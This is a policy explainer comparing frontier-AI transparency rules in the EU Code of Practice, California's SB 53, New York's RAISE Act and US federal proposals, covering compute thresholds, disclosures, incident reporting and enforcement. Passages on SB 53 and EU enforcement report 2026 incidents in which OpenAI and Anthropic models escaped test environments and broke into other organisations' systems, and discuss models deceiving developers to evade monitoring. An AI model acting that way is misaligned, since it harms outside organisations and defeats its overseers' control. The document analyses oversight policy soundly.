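# Can the United States, China and the European Union share transparency rules for frontier AI?

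## What would a common transparency regime for frontier AI be?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation. A transparency regime for frontier AI consists of rules requiring developers to disclose what they know about their models' dangers and what they are doing about them. The European Union, several US states and China have each written such rules separately. A common regime would link these rules so that a disclosure made in one place also counts in another. The most frequently proposed template is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

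The question matters now because the same few companies fall under several regimes. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted only 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. OpenAI signed the Code early, according to Prović (2025) in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief by an official of the EU's AI Office. OpenAI is also a Californian company, and California passed its own law two months later. New York has since passed another, the RAISE Act. A Chinese developer that offers a large enough model in Europe must meet the AI Act's duties in addition to making its filings at home. Incidents also crossed borders in 2026, including the one involving a Medicare portal, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. When a model from one country does harm in another, the authority that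 holds the developer's filings may not be the one dealing with the harm.

### Frontier models and training compute

A law cannot list frontier models by name, because the list would be out of date within months. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento instead chose a number that a company can estimate before a model is finished: training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that go into training it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or one multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives a decent estimate:

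training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model reads during training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, explains the factor of six on its methods page, *Estimation*. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should then change takes about four more, which makes about six in total.

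Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, so this model would exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

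A dense model uses every parameter on every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts, and for these Epoch AI counts only the parameters used per token. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the right estimate is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly put the model above both.

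A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is generous near a threshold, because a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true figure is 1.1 × 10^25.

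The rules also differ on which compute to count, so the same model could have two different official totals. Under the guidelines, a developer must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded. It may leave out safety testing and, when it makes a smaller model by distillation (training it to imitate a larger one), the compute that trained the larger model. The California Legislature listed the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but did not mention synthetic data.

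The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and nobody involved claims that it measures danger. The Commission also keeps the power to designate models below the threshold. The proxy may be getting worse. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training. One of these lets a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, which training compute doesn't include.

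A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. By Prović's account, the drafters of the Code meant its strictest chapter for 5 to 15 providers at a time, but in mid-2025 the 10^25 threshold already covered about 33 models. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above California's threshold of 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, counting only notable, publicly announced ones. If that holds, California's threshold now covers roughly as many models as Europe's did when the Code came out.

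### What a rule can ask for

Transparency rules for these models require some mix of a safety framework, a model report, incident reports, and access for outside examiners.

A safety framework is a company-wide document in which a developer states how it assesses severe risks, which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, and what it does when a model reaches one of them. Companies wrote such documents before any law required them, under names like "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". California's law requires the framework to address ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters; anyone who copies them has the model).

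A model report describes one model's risks, the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, calls these reports "basically system cards", after the documents that companies already publish when they launch a model. What the reports must contain varies a lot. In California, a developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue can satisfy the rule with little more than a release date, a way to contact the developer, the supported languages and the intended uses. Only developers with higher revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

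Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, or nearly has. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report under the Code contains, including the timeline, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause, and gives a deadline of 2 to 15 days for the first notice, depending on severity. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. What gets reported depends mostly on how each regime defines an incident. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives the theft of model weights as an example of a serious incident under the Code. SB 53 requires developers to report a theft only if it results in death, injury or some other catastrophic harm.

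The weakness of frameworks, model reports and incident reports is that the developer writes them. Giving outside examiners access lets someone else produce the evidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. It also describes how British and American government testers, given access to unreleased safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, found ways around them. The companies then used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

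A law can require developers to disclose how much access outside evaluators had without requiring developers to give them any. California requires large developers to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but a developer could lawfully answer "not at all". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for the state's governor, recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers as ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

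### Who sees the information

Developers can publish any of these documents or give them to a regulator in confidence. Publication lets researchers, journalists, customers and rival companies check a developer's claims. Confidential disclosure can be far more detailed, but its value depends on whether the regulator has the staff to read it.

California uses both publication and confidential reporting to government. A large developer must publish its safety framework, but it may redact trade secrets or anything whose disclosure would endanger security, as long as it describes the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally, by default every three months. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests. The EU relies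 more on reporting to the regulator. Signatories of the Code give their unredacted documents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, publication is limited to high-level summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks.

Developers have decent reasons for some of this secrecy. Details of how a company divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, and details of safeguards could help people or a misbehaving model get round them. Charnock and colleagues think developers would avoid most of these problems by publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive material to regulators and trusted third parties. They also note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should reveal about their internal use of models, so even a regulator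 entitled to a report may not learn much from it.

### Disclosing a risk and reducing it

A pure disclosure rule would not require developers to make their models safe. A developer could publish an accurate account of a serious danger, release the model anyway, and still comply.

Actual laws blur the line between requiring disclosure and regulating conduct. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, but it also makes a large developer comply with the framework it has published. The developer's promises become binding, though the developer still largely chooses how strict they are. The California Legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach, writing in the act that safety would also depend in part on developers taking due care. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. Its signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined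 that its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to hold it back, restrict it or fix it first.

Governments could create a common transparency regime by adopting the Code's reporting duties without its commitment not to proceed. Adopting the whole Code would create a common safety regime, which would require them to agree on much more.

### Four degrees of commonness

*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI, separates two meanings of "interoperable" that are often confused. Policies are interoperable when their requirements are similar and complying with one makes it easier to comply with another. Institutions are interoperable when their work fits together well enough for each to rely on the other. Adding one level below these and one above gives four degrees to which a regime can be common. The degree can vary within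 a regime. For example, governments might share incident reports closely but agree on nothing else.

In the weakest form of a common regime, companies use one set of documents everywhere and governments do nothing. A developer writes a single framework that meets the strictest rule it faces on each point, and submits it to every authority. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a framework could look like for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. California makes this approach easier by accepting the required information as part of a larger document, such as a system card. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the rules happen to be compatible, and a company can abandon it at any time.

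The next degree is similar national laws, or harmonisation in the ordinary sense. Each legislature passes its own act and each authority enforces it alone, but the definitions, thresholds and contents are close enough that one set of documents satisfies them all. US states offer a small-scale example. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and New York's RAISE Act deals with much of the same subject matter. Howell and Ifayemi want governments to start with the thresholds, since identical forms are of limited use if they apply to different models. They also warn against settling on the lowest common denominator.

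Under mutual recognition, the laws can differ, but each authority accepts compliance or an inspection under the other's rules as sufficient for its own. Medicines regulators in the EU and the United States can already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Prović suggests mutual recognition of AI assessments, so that a test of a model in one jurisdiction would not have to be repeated in another. Mutual recognition requires more of governments than similar laws do, because each authority has to trust work that it did not do and cannot fully supervise.

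The strongest form of common regime is a treaty with a shared inspectorate. States accept the same obligations and give a joint body the right to check compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, members declare certain chemical plants to an organisation in The Hague, which sends its own inspectors to visit them. The equivalent for frontier AI would be international inspectors with a right to examine models, test results and perhaps data centres, whether in California or Hangzhou.

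## What does the EU Code of Practice make developers disclose?

The Code is voluntary, so the duties behind it come from the AI Act. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold is only presumed to have such capabilities. Its provider, the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the EU market, can try to rebut that presumption.

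Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the model against digital and physical attack. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell out how to meet these duties.

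The articles are short. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, but it doesn't specify when to run tests or how much of the results to send to the European Commission. Most of the details below come from the Code.

### Why signing helps, and why it is not a "presumption of conformity"

Under Article 53(4) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and only compliance with it brings a "presumption of conformity". Some commentators, including CSET, overstate the Code's legal effect by saying that signing it brings this presumption, which CSET takes to mean that regulators will assume a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act.

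The difference could matter in a dispute, because a provider presumed to comply because it follows a standard could leave the Commission to prove a breach. A signatory of the Code can only offer its adherence as evidence, which the Commission can still find insufficient. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

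The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still meet every duty in the Act and work out for itself how to show that it has. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, thinks the Office expects providers either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, the Office already uses the Code to assess companies that haven't signed it.

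### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

The Code's first two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* turns the documentation duties of Article 53 into three measures. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists them: drawing up documentation and keeping it current, providing relevant information, and ensuring the quality and security of the provider's records.

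The main tool is a template called the Model Documentation Form. It follows two annexes to the Act, one for authorities and one for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. The annex for authorities covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method, the data, and the compute and energy used. The AI Office can request this information, as can national authorities that need it for their own supervision. Downstream providers receive what they need to integrate the model and understand its limits. Journalists, researchers and members of the public have no right to see either version, although a developer may choose to publish one.

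Developers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if they also publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. The European Commission's *Article 53* page states that this exception does not cover systemic-risk models, so an open-weight model above the threshold needs the same documentation as a closed one.

The Copyright chapter has less to do with safety. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions safeguards against infringing outputs, terms of use that prohibit infringement, and a contact point for rightsholders' complaints. The chapter matters here mainly because it divided the signatories.

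### One model through the Safety and Security chapter

The third chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Suppose a signatory is training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which is above the EU threshold.

The company first notifies the Commission that it has such a model. Its management must then approve a safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before launch. The company must send the AI Office the full text within five business days of approval. In the framework, the company must describe how it handles risk, list the points during training at which it will run lighter tests, state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and estimate when it expects to have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. At least once a year after launch, it must assess whether the framework is still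 adequate and record any times it failed to follow it. The company must also send the AI Office any updates to the framework, but the Code does not state the same requirement for this self-assessment.

Next comes the search for risks. The company must work through five broad areas (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and identify any systemic risks its model poses there. Four risks are compulsory, whatever that search turns up:

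- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to design or acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

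For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The tests must include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions can miss capabilities nobody expected. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical", so two companies could report the same label and mean different things by it.

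The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the Code requires it to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the current model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and people can get round safeguards. The company sets the thresholds within those limits, so its commitment not to proceed with unacceptable risks is only as strict as its own definition of unacceptable, unless the AI Office challenges that definition.

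The company must also state which attackers its security is meant to keep out. These must include a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company does not have to provide this protection for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### The model report

Companies make most of their disclosures in the model report. In it, the company justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and states what conditions would invalidate that justification. It reports all test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the model did as well as how it scored. The report also covers the limits of the safeguards, the principles the model is meant to follow, and how the company plans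 to develop the model over the next six months.

If outside evaluators took part, the company includes their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. If none did, it must explain why the Code permitted this. Signatories also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after launch, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

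A company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report without delay. The Code doesn't require the Office to approve the report, so a company could submit it on launch day and release the model before the Office's staff have finished reading. The company must then update the report when something undermines the report's reasoning, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

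A new model needs less outside evaluation and no public summary if the company can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenarios, and have no known differences that would add to the risk. This rule is sensible for a small variant of an existing product, but it depends heavily on which benchmarks are chosen.

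### When something goes wrong

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. The clock starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
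| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The company follows up at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report no later than 60 days after that. The deadline for reporting a death is later than the one for a data breach, possibly because authorities can still limit the damage from a cyberattack or a failing power grid if they hear about it quickly. Samwald and colleagues don't give a reason for the order.

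The deadlines above apply only to serious incidents, not to near misses. A near miss can still oblige a company to review its framework or update its model report, and data on near misses may form part of a later incident report. For example, a company whose model almost caused a blackout would have to reconsider its safety case, but would not necessarily have to tell the AI Office within two days.

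### What stays with the AI Office

The public never sees most of what developers disclose under the Code. The Code does not specify who decides when a public summary is necessary, so in practice the company makes the initial decision.

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | The published summary | The same summary, under the Act itself |
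| Technical documentation | On request | Nothing compulsory |
| Safety framework | Full text | A summary, where necessary for systemic risk |
| Model report | Full text, less anything national security law requires the company to redact | A summary of results and safeguards, where necessary for systemic risk |
| Incident reports | Initial, follow-up and final reports | Nothing compulsory |
| Detailed records of architecture, tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing compulsory |

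Even the summaries may leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The one document that every provider must publish, the training summary, is meant mainly for copyright holders and contains little about danger. Because the valuable part of the EU's disclosures is not public, another government that wanted it would need its own copy from the company, or an agreement with the Commission that dealt with the Act's confidentiality rules.

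### How it was drafted, and who signed

Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds, and the Commission's AI Office ran the process. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), one working group dealt with transparency and copyright and three others with safety and security. Their chairs were mostly academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chairs took written comments on each draft and met providers in workshops. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until 15 January 2025, contained commitments, measures and performance indicators, but the final safety chapter has only commitments and measures. According to Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), more than 1,400 stakeholders took part in the consultation, and substantive disagreements among them delayed the Code by two months, to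 10 July 2025.

On 1 August 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Many of the others are small European firms for which the safety chapter is probably irrelevant.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The company said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that the rest of the Code was harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

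Kaplan's second objection has some force, because the Act doesn't mention five random samples per evaluation or 30-day limits on delaying outside research. But a code that only repeated the Act would be useless as guidance, and Meta remains free to propose its own way of complying. xAI's choice is more relevant to a common regime, because it accepted the safety chapter, which is the most demanding, and rejected the one on copyright. Governments that wanted to borrow from the Code could also adopt the safety chapter without the copyright chapter.

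None of the well-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, appeared on the list. Their absence doesn't exempt them from the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

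The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main changes as new prohibitions and later dates for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. It reports that model providers' duties have applied since August 2025 and the power to fine them since August 2026, and that the Omnibus changed neither. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, likewise concluded that the proposed delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over these companies. The Omnibus did give providers of some existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-made content, but this does not change the frontier safety duties.

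The Commission can now request information, evaluate models itself, order providers to reduce risks, and have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Article 101 of the Act caps fines for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The power to evaluate models goes furthest beyond companies' self-reporting. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials or independent experts demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. They may also require the provider to switch off logging so that it can't see what they test. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model's release on an initial finding of a breach, before it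 opens formal proceedings.

Using these powers requires staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Pour Demain, a policy organisation cited by Lawfare, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, but only as advisers.

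Perhaps partly for that reason, the Office prefers to talk to companies first. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The first formal step came within weeks, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside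 evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

Accounts also differ on how many companies received questions. Euractiv wrote that more than 30 had received the copyright questions alone. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later gave figures of about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, which fit a total of around 30. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

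The recipients of these requests, which many reports called binding, probably had to reply but faced no immediate penalty if they didn't. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but can be fined for a misleading answer. Requests about models fall under a different article, however, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with them. Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for not answering.

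The AI Office has since concentrated on the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models under test broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report in October that the Office was investigating both companies, and noted that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The Code's signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents over a model's entire life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a court might still have to decide how far the Act reaches.

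In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December it had not publicly announced a fine or formal proceedings against any model provider.

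## How close is US law to the Code, and could Congress close the gap?

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts, including the Code's Safety and Security chapter and six state bills. All nine require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and act to reduce them. But the state laws differ from the Code in which models and harms they cover, and in how much a regulator gets to see. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would remove several of these differences, but it is unlikely to become law in its present form.

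### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days and within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, must publish a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and report on internal use.

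How much these duties amount to depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
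- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's wording on cyberattacks leaves a large gap. If a criminal group directs a model throughout an attack on a power grid, the attack has human oversight, so it seems to fall outside the definition even if the damage runs to billions. The Code's cyber-offence category, by contrast, covers models that help people carry out such attacks. California also leaves out large-scale manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

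The definition of an incident is narrow too. A loss of control, like a theft of model weights, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' computers. If a similar escape hurts nobody and does only modest damage, the developer must report it to California only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that meets these conditions.

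The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU can fine up to 3%. I expect public embarrassment to matter more than the fine to a company that size.

The act supports that pressure by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and by protecting employees responsible for handling safety incidents who report dangers to the authorities.

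The act lets the state pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government, but doesn't list foreign regulators as recipients. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents with the names removed. The EU's AI Office might learn something from that summary, but the act gives it no way to request the underlying reports.

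### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two laws now require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Like California's law, New York's therefore leaves out cyberattacks that people direct.

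New York's main additions are a shorter deadline and a dedicated regulator. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS, while California normally gives them 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules under it. If that power is broad enough, the office might be able to ask for some of the detail the Code requires without new state legislation.

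Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to use outside evaluators, a duty California and New York both considered and dropped. An early version of New York's RAISE Act included it, but the signed text did not. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The requirement puts Illinois closer than the other two states to the Code, under which a company without outside evaluators must explain why the Code permitted that. A pending Michigan bill would impose the same duty. A Massachusetts bill would follow California in requiring developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

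California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills includes that requirement. CSIS concludes that the states' strictest proposals have failed, while the ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. Much of these laws' resemblance to the Code comes from the same source, since both start from the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing.

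### Does following the Code count in the United States?

Under SB 53, complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document can count as complying with California's incident reporting rules if the state's Office of Emergency Services designates that document. "Federal" here means issued by the US government, so the clause doesn't support the claim in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* that the EU AI Act is an example of a comparable "federal" standard California would accept in place of duplicate filings. According to Davis Polk, New York's office has a similar power to designate federal laws or guidance on incident reporting.

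Under California's clause, the Office of Emergency Services first finds that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own and aims to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard instead. After that, the developer complies with state law by meeting the federal standard and breaks state law if it fails to do so.

Because the Office can designate guidance documents, a federal agency could publish guidance on incident reporting modelled on the Code, with the Code's list of incidents and deadlines no looser than California's. If the Office then designated it, companies could use one reporting system for Brussels and Sacramento without a new act of Congress. But the administration would have to want this, and companies could still choose to follow California's own rules.

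Nothing similar exists for frameworks or model reports. SB 53 doesn't mention the Code, though it requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates international standards. A developer can still reuse its EU documents, but in California it would have to publish much of what it gives the AI Office in confidence.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four colleagues. Its main duties, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), closely follow SB 53. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish frameworks, and catastrophic risk would have the same thresholds of 50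 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Incident reports would go to the federal testing centre, which would also license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Besides the frontier safety laws, Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013 among those affected. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and is probably the nearest American equivalent to the EU's training summary. Overriding it would have moved the United States further from EU rules.

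On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. It defines a large developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

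These tests would classify some companies differently from California's. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over the three years would count as large under SB 53 but not under the federal bill.

The FRONTIER Act has two layers of outside checking. A large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depended on the result. A very large developer would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. An auditor might find that a company had kept every promise in a weak framework, but only the verification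 organisation would have to point out the weakness.

If the verification organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

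Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles rather than a bill. They include safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to the National Law Review. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), these reports would cover loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards, and unsafe attempts by AI systems to improve themselves.

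| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Cantwell's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Public frameworks and transparency reports; incident reports to the federal testing centre | Public frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audits; incident reports to the Commerce Department, normally within 72 hours | Prompt reports of material safety and security incidents |
| Outside checks | Licensed verification organisation for every large developer | Annual audit for large developers; licensed verification organisation as well for very large ones | Independent audits before release |
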